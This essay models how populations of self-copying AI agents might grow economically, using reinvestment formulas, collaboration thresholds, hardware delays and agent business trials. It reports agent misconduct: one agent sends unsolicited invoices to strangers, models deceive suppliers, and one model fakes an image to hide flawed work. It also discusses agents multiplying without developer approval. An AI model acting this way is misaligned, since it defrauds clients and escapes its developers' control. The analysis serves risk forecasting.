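Some of these steps already work. An agent can write and deliver a web page, buy computing by the token, and start another instance of itself with a file of notes. The outcome depends more on the price of the job, the cost of doing it and the chance that the client accepts the result, all of which are assumed. A fairly small difference in reliability determines whether the population survives, because the agent spends $30 whether or not the client pays. If clients reject one job in four, it earns $30 on average and has nothing left over. If they reject one in three, the $50 runs out and the line of copies ends.

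The scenario also assumes enough demand. A million such agents, each doing one $40 job a day, would need clients to spend $14.6 billion a year on small programming jobs. Long before there were that many agents, they would be bidding against each other, and a price cut from $40 to $30 would eliminate their profit. They would then have to find other kinds of work or do the jobs with less computing. The scenario depends, too, on freelance sites letting agents open accounts and on somebody handling refunds, taxes and fees.

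Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated simple server programs that rent their own machines and pay for new ones. In the simulation, the population lasted only if income exceeded rent.

### Growth that needs a minimum population

In the basic formula, a population that can grow at all can grow from a single copy, but a fixed cost creates a minimum size for growth. Suppose the company in the worked example also has to spend $1 billion a year on training, however many copies it runs. Each copy contributes $37,500 a year after running costs and replacement, so the company needs about 27,000 copies to cover the training bill. With fewer copies than that, the population shrinks unless investors support it. With more, it grows at a rate that approaches 0.75 as the training bill becomes small relative to the copies' total contribution.

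Dwarkesh Patel sees such economies of scale in Anthropic's accounts, because its revenue has been growing tenfold a year while its compute has only tripled. But better models would also raise revenue per chip, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the gain comes from size.

Cooperation can produce a threshold too. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, study a population whose members try to add new members. They are concerned with agents that multiply without their developers' approval, but the equations don't depend on that. If each agent works alone, the growth rate is

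g = (κq − μ)/τ

Here q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of new agents that a success adds, μ is the share of existing agents lost during an attempt, and τ is how long an attempt takes. In the reinvestment formula, the gains, κq/τ, replace s(v − c)/k, and the losses, μ/τ, replace d. A population of any size grows if q is greater than μ/κ.

Crawley and Tanaka then let all N agents work together on one attempt. The chance of success becomes p(N), which rises with the number of agents:

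p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

N₀ is the size of a tested population, and p₀ is its success rate. The exponent β measures the gain from collaboration. Each time the population doubles, the chance of failure is multiplied by 2^(−β). The derivation treats the task as a search through a branching tree, in which each extra step of depth takes several times more work and solves a fixed share of the remaining cases.

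The population now grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which happens above a critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In one example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, growth requires a 20 percent success rate, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent, so reaching the required rate takes nearly five doublings, to about 463 agents. A developer who tested 16 agents would see the population die out, even though 500 copies of the same model would multiply.

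Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

The threshold is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results that OpenAI published for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security benchmark and a benchmark for finding information on the web. Their estimates range from 0.025 to 0.328. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold is about 1,800 agents at the lowest estimate and 23 at the highest. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from three team sizes, and neither benchmark tests whether agents can add members to a population.

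The result also depends on how the agents' work adds up. In the main version, twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. If the agents partly duplicate each other's efforts, the threshold in one variant rises to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck caps the total work, the threshold is about 550, and no population grows when β is below about 0.026. If crowding makes large groups less productive, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

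The model's growth also depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the population, so 1,000 agents gain ten times as many new agents as 100 do. If a success added a fixed number instead, the gain per agent would shrink as the population grew, and growth would eventually stop. Crawley and Tanaka also leave out scarcity, so the population in their model grows without limit once it passes the threshold.

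Their equation tracks the average outcome, which can mislead when all the agents share each attempt. Suppose a success adds 50 percent to the population and every attempt uses up 10 percent of it. The break-even chance of success is again 20 percent. With one success in five attempts, the population is multiplied by 1.4 once and by 0.9 four times, which leaves it 8 percent smaller. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become very large. For a typical population to grow, the chance of success has to exceed about 24 percent, which raises the threshold in the example from 463 agents to about 1,900. Lo and Zhao use long-run compounded growth to work out which AI lineages prevail when their members can all fail at once.

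Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. There is little evidence to settle whether one is. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover teams of at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled tests, measure how the success rate changes, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model.

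## How the doubling time changes with cost, output and delay

The company in the worked example doubles its copies every 11 months. It can do this because each copy earns $60,000 a year, costs $10,000 a year to run and needs $50,000 of hardware, a quarter of which wears out each year. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI that can do a whole job. An error in them could barely change the doubling time, or it could mean that the number of copies never doubles. The effect depends mostly on how far earnings exceed costs and how long new hardware takes to arrive.

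### Earnings that barely cover costs

Suppose customers pay half as much, or $30,000 a year. The copy still makes $20,000 above its running costs, which sounds like a decent business. But the growth rate falls by four-fifths:

g = (30,000 − 10,000)/50,000 − 0.25 = 0.15

The doubling time is now 4.6 years. The first $22,500 a copy earns only keeps the population at its current size, because $10,000 goes to running the copy and $12,500 to replacing worn-out hardware.

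| Yearly earnings per copy | Left over for growth | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $97,500 | 1.95 | 4.3 months |
| $60,000 | $37,500 | 0.75 | 11 months |
| $30,000 | $7,500 | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| $25,000 | $2,500 | 0.05 | 14 years |
| $22,500 | nothing | 0 | never |
| $20,000 | −$2,500 | −0.05 | halves every 14 years |

A copy that earns $20,000 still brings in twice its running cost, but the population shrinks because hardware fails faster than the profit can replace it.

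With the other inputs fixed, a 1 percent change in earnings per copy, v, changes the growth rate, g, by v/(v − 22,500) percent. That is 1.6 percent when copies earn $60,000, 4 percent at $30,000 and 10 percent at $25,000. If competition forces a 10 percent price cut, the doubling time rises from 11 to 13 months for copies that were earning $60,000, and from 4.6 to 7.7 years for copies that were earning $30,000.

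Errors in the other inputs also matter more when margins are thin. If hardware lasts six years instead of four, the $60,000 population doubles in 10 months rather than 11, while the $30,000 population doubles in 3 years rather than 4.6. In the original example, either doubling the price of hardware or halving the share of the surplus that the owners reinvest cuts g to 0.25 and lengthens the doubling time to 2.8 years. If the owners take three-quarters of the surplus, growth stops.

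Early populations may well be close to break-even, because a firm has a reason to hand over a job as soon as a copy does it slightly more cheaply than a person, when the margin is still small. Forecasts made at that point would be very unreliable, and small improvements would speed growth up a lot. At $25,000, a 10 percent rise in earnings doubles the growth rate.

### How much hardware does one person's work need?

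The hardware cost k is harder to estimate than earnings because it depends on how much compute it takes to do one person's work. One way to guess that amount is to estimate how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Modeling each signal with 1 to 100 arithmetic operations gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

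Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Artificial networks that imitate the retina, scaled up to the whole brain, suggest 10^16 to 10^20, which he treats as weak evidence that his main range is too low. But he finds the arguments for smaller numbers more convincing than those for larger ones, and his method looks for an amount that would suffice rather than the minimum. He compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that so many bricks are enough to build a bridge, though a better design might use far fewer.

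A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $425,000, including a share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. It can do about 30 × 10^15 operations per second at the low numerical precision that running a model allows. If each brain-sized copy needs 10^15 operations per second, the server could run 30 of them around the clock. People work about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the 30 copies would do the work of about 130 employees.

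The hardware for one human-equivalent then costs about $3,300. If each human-equivalent earns $60,000 a year, the server brings in $7.8 million a year and pays for itself in 20 days, excluding running costs. To pay for itself in a week, it would have to replace people who earn about $170,000 a year each.

Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match a human brain runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, and the payback time varies by the same factor of 10,000. At 10^13, the server pays for itself in about five hours. At 10^17, it does the work of 1.3 people and takes more than five years to pay for itself. If a quarter of the hardware wears out each year, a population with a five-year payback shrinks even if electricity is free.

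On these figures, the AI population keeps growing unless a human-equivalent needs more than about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, more than 70 times Carlsmith's central guess. But that margin depends on running the chips at full rated speed. When Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could deploy, it allowed for only about 2.4 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, a fifteenth of the speed assumed here. At that speed, the same $425,000 server does the work of eight or nine people, at a hardware cost of about $50,000 per person.

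The worked example happens to use the same figure. With running costs included, growth in that example stops when k reaches $200,000, so the population can grow only if a human-equivalent needs less than four times the compute in Carlsmith's central guess. His range extends to a hundred times that guess, so a brain-based estimate isn't enough to show that a population of copies would grow at all.

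Evidence from working models brings k back down to about $3,500, using Epoch AI's token-based median of about 15 human-equivalents per chip, or 120 per server. The low end of Epoch AI's range would put k at about $60,000, and k could be far higher for work that takes a model a great deal of thinking.

### Waiting for the hardware

With k at $3,300, the formula gives a doubling time of two weeks, less time than it takes to order, receive and install a server. The formula assumes that money earned today pays for copies that start working today, and the error from this assumption grows as the population grows faster.

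Let L be the delay between paying for hardware and using it. Let A be the growth rate that the population would have without a delay, and leave hardware losses aside for now. The copies that start work at time t are the ones that the population paid for at time t − L:

change in N per year = A × N(t − L)

If the population grows at a steady rate g, then N(t − L) is N(t) divided by e^(gL). Substituting this and dividing both sides by N(t) gives

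g = A/e^(gL), or g × e^(gL) = A

This equation has no simple solution for g, but g is quick to find by trial and error. When A = 12, the population doubles every three weeks if there is no delay. A six-month delay lowers g to about 2.9, so the population doubles every 2.9 months.

If A fell by half to 6, perhaps because each copy cost twice as much, the doubling time without a delay would rise from three weeks to six. With the six-month delay, it would rise only from 2.9 months to 4.

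The reason is that the hardware arriving today reflects what the population could afford six months ago. When A is 12, the population has grown more than fourfold since then, so arriving hardware is less than a quarter of what today's copies could pay for. When A is 6, the population has grown less than threefold, so the share is more than a third. Slower growth reduces the effect of the delay, which offsets part of the loss from more expensive copies. In general, a 1 percent change in A changes g by 1/(1 + gL) percent, or 0.4 percent in the example with A = 12.

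The next table applies this to Carlsmith's range, using the $425,000 server at full speed and earnings of $60,000 per human-equivalent. It again includes the 25 percent yearly hardware loss.

| Operations per second for one human-equivalent | Doubling time, no delay | Half-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 hours | 25 days | 2.6 months |
| 10^14 | 33 hours | 38 days | 3.8 months |
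| 10^15 | 14 days | 2.5 months | 6.6 months |
| 10^16 | 5 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10^17 | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |

Between the first and fourth rows, the hardware cost rises a thousandfold. The doubling time also rises about a thousandfold without a delay, but only elevenfold with a half-year delay and about sevenfold with a two-year delay. So if copies are cheap, a forecaster should focus on estimating the delay, L, rather than the exact cost.

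A delay between ordering hardware and receiving it doesn't change the break-even point, because a population that isn't growing is the same size at both times. A population near break-even is therefore almost as fragile with a delay as without one. With a half-year delay, the company in the worked example doubles its copies every 16 months instead of every 11. If earnings fall to $30,000, the delay lengthens the doubling time from 4.6 years to 5.5.

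### How long the wait is

Epoch AI estimates that a buyer of tens of thousands of GPUs waits roughly half a year, based partly on a six-month expansion of a Meta supercomputer by 10,000 chips. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs often need a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the wait for chips is now at or beyond the long end of this range. New orders for Nvidia's B300 chips take 26 to 40 weeks, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which cites supply-chain sources quoted by the Taiwanese outlet China Times. The GB300, which pairs the chip with a general-purpose processor, takes 14 to 26 weeks. Desmond (2026), in *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope*, describes lead times of 6, 12 or 18 months for data centre equipment.

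Buildings and electricity take longer. The very large sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. The low figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. In most American markets, a data centre's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build, but Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the national average wait for power at four years.

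These waits overstate L in some ways. A company usually pays for a building in stages, so the average dollar waits for only about half the construction time. Waiting for power costs little money, and a company can join the queue years before it needs the electricity. An advanced chip spends only about three months in the factory, so part of the wait for chips is also a queue. One buyer can pay to skip that queue, but a population of copies that wants most of the world's chip output can't.

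An owner who is confident of future earnings can also borrow money to order hardware early. The delay then no longer limits that owner's growth, although the lender takes the risk that the copies won't earn enough to repay the loan. Chip makers face a similar risk because they have to build factories before the orders arrive. If they build cautiously, early orders only lengthen the queue.

The delay L probably grows with the population. A small population can rent existing machines almost immediately. A larger one needs new chips but can put them in existing buildings, which seems likely to take about half a year. After that it needs new buildings and power supplies, for which one to two years is a reasonable guess. With A = 12, the doubling time rises from three weeks with no delay to 2.9 months with a half-year delay and 7 months with a two-year delay. With a four-year delay it would be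 about a year, even though each copy pays for itself in a month.

### Copies that keep getting cheaper

The calculations so far assume that each copy costs the same as the last. In practice, the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Binder argues that even if the first AI able to do all human work cost as much as human workers, it would cost a fraction of that within a year.

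Under the formula, a population whose copies each earn $22,500 only just breaks even at first, so it doesn't grow. After one quarter, when running costs and hardware costs are both 47 percent lower, it doubles every 21 months. After a full year it doubles in about six and a half weeks, or a little over four months with a half-year delay. By then it could be growing faster than any AI company.

Those figures assume that the copies still earn $22,500. If rival companies can run equally cheap copies, customers may get most of the saving through lower prices. A cheaper copy speeds up growth only if its earnings fall by less than its costs.

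If copies keep getting cheaper, growth can be superexponential even if none of them does any research. Suppose earnings and running costs stay as in the original example, while the cost of a copy, k, starts at $50,000 and halves every year. Without a delay, the population grows 3.3-fold in the first year, 14-fold in the second and 250-fold in the third. By the start of the fourth year it would double about once a month. With a half-year delay it would double roughly every four months, still much faster than at the start.

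Hardware prices can also rise. Desmond reports that some server prices have gone up by more than 125 percent. A 125 percent increase would raise k from $50,000 to about $112,000 and lengthen the example's doubling time from 11 months to 3.6 years. Better software can cut the hardware each copy needs while a shortage raises the price of that hardware, so a population grows faster only if the software improves faster than the price rises.

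A larger population can also make its own copies cheaper. Epoch AI starts from the fact that developers can often trade compute used for training against compute used for running the model. They can, for example, train a small model on a large model's answers, which takes extra compute once but saves some on every later task. If doubling the inference compute doubles the output of a given model, and the trade works at a constant rate, the relation is

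output = constant × I × T^z

I is the compute for running the model and T is the compute for training it. The exponent z measures how much inference compute a developer saves by training more. Epoch AI estimates that z is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. When z is 1, a developer who doubles both I and T gets four times the output from twice the compute, because it has twice as much compute for running copies and each copy needs only half as much.

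In the reinvestment formula, extra training lowers k, but the company has to pay for the training first. If the example company spends half of its surplus on training, s falls to 0.5 and g falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The new model must then run on half the hardware per copy just to bring g back to 0.75. A large company can recover a fixed training cost more easily than a small one.

The trade between training and inference usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, although Epoch AI points out that a company expanding both together never has to push it far in either direction. The calculation also holds prices steady while output quadruples, which is a strong assumption about customer demand.

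### When the copies do the research

Copies could also work on the research that makes copies cheaper. Then the speed of the research would depend on the number of copies, which depends on past research. Economists usually describe research with an equation from Charles Jones, which Ord sets out as follows:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

From here on, A is the efficiency of AI software, measured as the work it does per unit of compute. R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

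If AI does all the research, R is the compute available for research multiplied by A, because more efficient software runs more researchers on the same chips. With the compute held fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is superexponential when the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, who produce 2^λ times as much research, but the next doubling requires 2^β times as much. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, each takes 15 percent longer, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

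That condition covers only software and leaves out money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once, with progress in one speeding up the others. It also includes an economic loop, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential when these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

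In a simplified model of the economic loop, suppose each doubling of efficiency raises profits enough to pay for another half doubling of compute. The number of AI researchers then rises by one and a half doublings instead of one, so the condition for acceleration becomes 1.5 × λ > β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the software loop alone would fade, but the two loops together accelerate because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9, which is more than 0.8. A population of copies that reinvests its earnings can therefore accelerate in cases where one limited to a fixed set of computers can't.

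Davidson and colleagues fit a simulation to trends in AI progress. When they automate all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

The evidence on whether real research meets the condition is mixed. Chan and colleagues report supporting estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which put the return on software research between 1.2 and 1.9. This return is roughly the ratio of λ to β, so any value above 1 means acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop alone about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress, the loop in which AI designs better chips 65 percent, and the loop in which AI helps to produce more chips 80 percent. These probabilities are judgments, and they rest on mathematical work by two of the economists behind the six-year simulation,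 so they add little independent support.

One reason for doubt is that research has been getting harder for a long time. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) replies that effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, grows about 10-fold a year, so in a little over a year the same budget could run 18 times as many AI researchers. The paper acknowledges that part of this growth comes from spending more on hardware, so the increase on a fixed budget would be slower. Without the 2.6-fold yearly growth in the world's AI compute, the 18-fold increase would take a little over two years, which is still far less than the decades over which chip research became 18 times more demanding.

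AI researchers also have to run experiments on the same chips that they run on. If progress depends mainly on experiments, adding copies will make each one wait longer for results, and λ will be much lower than it is for human researchers today. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed on whether this would prevent an acceleration driven by software alone. The constraint matters less if the copies are also paying for new chips, since those can run experiments too.

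The economists Jones and Tonetti object more broadly that growth depends on the weakest links. If copies did 95 percent of research work instantly and people did the rest at today's pace, research would go 20 times faster but no more. Davidson and colleagues answer that such bottlenecks don't change their result if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. For instance, if people's share of the work halves each year, the maximum research speed doubles each year. The dispute is therefore about how fast the last few percent of tasks can be automated, and nobody has good data on that.

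The six-year date could be wrong in either direction. Ord's point about generation times applies to delays in both research and hardware supply, so a simulation that leaves out these delays will tend to put the explosion too early. Ord also notes that this kind of model counts only efficiency gains, which supply more researchers of the same quality. Smarter researchers could speed up progress further.

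Even if the condition holds, the acceleration could be gradual. If λ is 0.6, Ho and Whitfill's lower estimate of λ/β, 1.2, implies that β is 0.5, and each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last. The software would have to become about 1,000 times more efficient before its doubling time halved. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 3.7 years, compared with five years at a steady pace. At the upper estimate of 1.9, they would take about 2.4 years.

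## Whether each new copy would earn more than it costs

The growth rates worked out so far assume an income, usually $60,000 a year per copy. Tests from the past year or so allow a rough check of that assumption. They show that agents have become fairly good at finishing jobs they are given but are still bad at finding customers.

### Jobs that somebody hands over

The Remote Labor Index measures how much real freelance work an agent can do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including logos, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the median was 11.5 hours and $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in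 which a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly. Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported 2.5 percent when the test came out. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with about half that.

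If clients paid only for work of professional standard, an agent's expected income per attempt would be the automation rate times the average price. The table compares this income with the testers' limit on an agent's spending per project. The November limit is assumed to be the same as July's.

| Date | Best automation rate | Expected income per project | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
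| October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $150 (assumed) |

An agent that spent up to the limit would have lost money in 2025 and in July 2026, and would have made about $110 per project by November. This assumes the same success rate on cheap and expensive projects, which seems fair because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. But at $150 per attempt, Fable 5.2 would still lose money on the median project, because a project has to pay more than $363 for it to break even.

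One average project a day would bring in about $95,000 a year and cost up to $55,000, leaving around $40,000, which is fairly close to the $50,000 surplus in the worked example. As with rented machines, growth would then depend mostly on finding enough projects.

A real agent would probably earn less, because it can't reliably tell which of its results are good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model, and the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was malformed. An agent that delivered everything it made would disappoint nearly six clients in ten, and its ratings would soon fall.

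The projects in the index also come with a client and a clear brief, and they exclude work that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

### Jobs the agent has to find

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which AI models had to find their own clients. Seven models each got a computer, a bank account with $300, an email address, a way to take card payments, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sold nothing, and the only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

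Together the agents spent about $2,800 on tokens, or $400 each. Most of that probably went to reading, since they read 38 tokens for every token they wrote. At that rate of spending, one agent costs about $49,000 a year to run, even though almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial. A copy in the worked example costs $22,500 a year, including wear on its hardware.

Some agents tried to make money dishonestly. After hitting limits on outgoing email, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who hadn't ordered anything. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices.

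Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published a trial with newer models and stricter rules in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and the sale of anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

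| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business, before computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable's businesses, which sold products such as funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, took in 41 cents for every dollar they spent. Fable turned 1.7 percent of advert clicks into purchases, compared with typically about 4 percent for businesses run by people. At 4 percent, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering the $1,710 spent, not counting computing costs. If each agent spent as much per hour on tokens as in the Bottleneck Labs trial, Fable's average loss would triple. The agents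 also had only three days, which is a short time to build up a business.

Agents make a profit in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds, while some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business. The best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, ended with $15,515 on average. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, which would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million (thezvi, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Reading costs extra. If the model read as much per written token as Bottleneck Labs' agents did, with no discount for text it had already read, reading would cost at least $18,000, which is more than the profit.

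In the simulation, a software command moves the stock into the machine, but a real owner would have to pay somebody to do that. Success at freelance projects also doesn't guarantee success here. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5.2, the leader on the Remote Labor Index, came only 12th. It suspected that it was in a test, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

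None of the agents in these trials paid for its own computing with lawful sales to real customers. By contrast, in the Rogue Replication Timeline, an offshoot of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, about 100,000 self-replicating AIs are running by November 2026.

A population of copies can cover its costs today if people find the work for it. By Dylan Patel's figures, Anthropic's revenue can be several times its computing costs. Its customers already know what they want done, and they check the results. But the number of people able to find work for the copies then limits the population's growth.

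### Why the millionth copy earns less

The basic growth formula holds earnings per copy, v, constant. A simple demand curve shows what happens when owners have to cut prices to find work for more copies. Suppose the first copies earn $60,000 a year, and each additional million lowers everyone's earnings by $375. With n as the number of copies in millions, and the other inputs from the worked example:

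v = 60,000 − 375n

g = (v − 10,000)/50,000 − 0.25 = 0.75 × (1 − n/100)

When there are few copies, the growth rate is close to the original 0.75. It falls linearly as the number of copies grows and reaches zero at 100 million, where each copy earns the $22,500 it costs. Biologists call this logistic growth and use it to model animal populations with limited food.

| Year | Copies if earnings stay fixed | Copies if earnings fall | Earnings per copy | Doubling time |
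|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | $59,600 | 11 months |
| 2 | 4.5 million | 4.3 million | $58,400 | 12 months |
| 4 | 20 million | 17 million | $53,700 | 13 months |
| 6 | 90 million | 48 million | $42,100 | 21 months |
| 8 | 400 million | 80 million | $29,900 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | 1.8 billion | 95 million | $24,400 | 18 years |

For the first four years, an observer would have trouble telling the S-curve from an exponential curve. If the market were ten times larger, so that each extra million copies lowered earnings by only $37.50, the maximum population would rise to a billion copies, but growth would level off only about three years later.

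The steepness of the real demand curve is unknown, but one simulation gives a small example of the effect. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three models running vending machines alone and then side by side at one location. Their average final balance fell by 22 percent, from about $11,400 to $8,900. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four shared games but still ended with 27 percent less than it made alone. All three models also deceived suppliers, so they didn't earn even these simulated profits entirely honestly.

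Freelancers on Upwork face a similar pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, that followed 49,610 freelancers through more than two million contracts. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the types of work most exposed to AI. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. These changes are modest and concern human workers. But clients have little reason to pay more when many sellers can do equally good work, and copies of one model are more alike than any group of freelancers.

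An agent that sells its work also competes with its own model, because clients can often give the task to a chatbot directly. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, says that Upwork's management saw AI hit contracts of $500 or less particularly hard. In 2025, the number of writing projects on the site fell by 32 percent and translation projects by 20 percent. On such tasks, an independent agent can't charge much more than the price of the tokens plus whatever the client will pay to avoid the trouble of using a chatbot. Most of the income goes to the model's developer, who decides whether to reinvest it.

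### When copies bid up the price of chips

More copies can also raise k, the hardware cost per copy. Suppose that earnings stay at $60,000, but factories can supply hardware for only 20 million new copies a year. A quarter of the hardware wears out each year, so once there are 80 million copies, the whole year's output goes to replacements and the population can't grow further. The copies then have a combined surplus of $4 trillion a year. If they spend it all on those 20 million sets of hardware, the price rises to $200,000 per copy, which is four times the original and the price at which growth stops in the worked example.

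The chip makers then collect the surplus. They have a strong incentive to spend it on more factories, so the ceiling lasts only until they can build them. The population in the worked example grows more slowly than the world's chip stock, so it wouldn't cause a shortage by itself, but it would compete with every other buyer of chips.

So far, rising chip rents have at most slowed the fall in the cost of a copy. Fable 5.2 was considerably cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic released it in a year of rising rents. A population that doubled every few weeks would be a much stronger test of whether the cost of a copy keeps falling, because neither software nor factories improve that fast.

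### Wages of minds that can be copied

In a 1994 essay, Robin Hanson examined how competition would affect the wages of uploads, people who have transferred their minds into computers. If an uploaded engineer earns much more than it costs to rent the computer that runs her, somebody can profit by making a second copy, which needs no training, and then a third. Each copy adds to the supply of engineers and lowers the wage, so copying stays profitable until the wage falls to roughly the cost of running one more copy, including its computer.

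Even if most uploads refuse to be copied or to work for so little, a few willing ones are enough, because each can be copied to fill as many jobs as there are computers to run the copies. Refusal would limit AI agents even less, since the company that runs a model decides how many copies there are.

In the reinvestment formula, Hanson's argument lowers v until it barely exceeds the full cost of a copy. Investors will still want some return. If they can get 10 percent a year elsewhere, they stop adding copies when

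v = c + (d + 0.10) × k = 10,000 + 0.35 × 50,000 = 27,500

Each copy then earns $27,500, and if its owner reinvests everything, g is 0.10, so the population doubles about every seven years instead of every 11 months. Even that pace requires demand to grow 10 percent a year, or the extra copies will push earnings down further. Total wealth can still be enormous. Customers get cheap work, and whoever owns things that copies can't multiply, such as land, can charge more for them.

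Hanson's argument assumes competition. A single company with a much better model could keep prices high by running fewer copies. On the demand curve used above, its profit peaks at 50 million copies, which earn $41,250 each and leave the company about $940 billion a year after running costs and replacement. It could afford more copies, but each extra million would lower the income from the others by more than its own profit. A monopoly would therefore keep the surplus that competition removes, and would have no reason to spend it on more copies. Exponential growth would end in either case, but earlier under a monopoly.

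### New uses, and copies as customers

Economists who expect continued growth reply that cheaper work creates more demand for it. The usual measure is the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in the amount sold when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε is constant, the number of copies that can find work is proportional to v^(−ε).

If a million copies earn $60,000 each, the population can grow until earnings fall to $22,500 per copy. If ε is 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price, and the population can reach only 2.7 million. The limit is 7 million if ε is 2 and 135 million if ε is 5. Unless costs fall, the population can double many times only if customers buy much more as prices drop.

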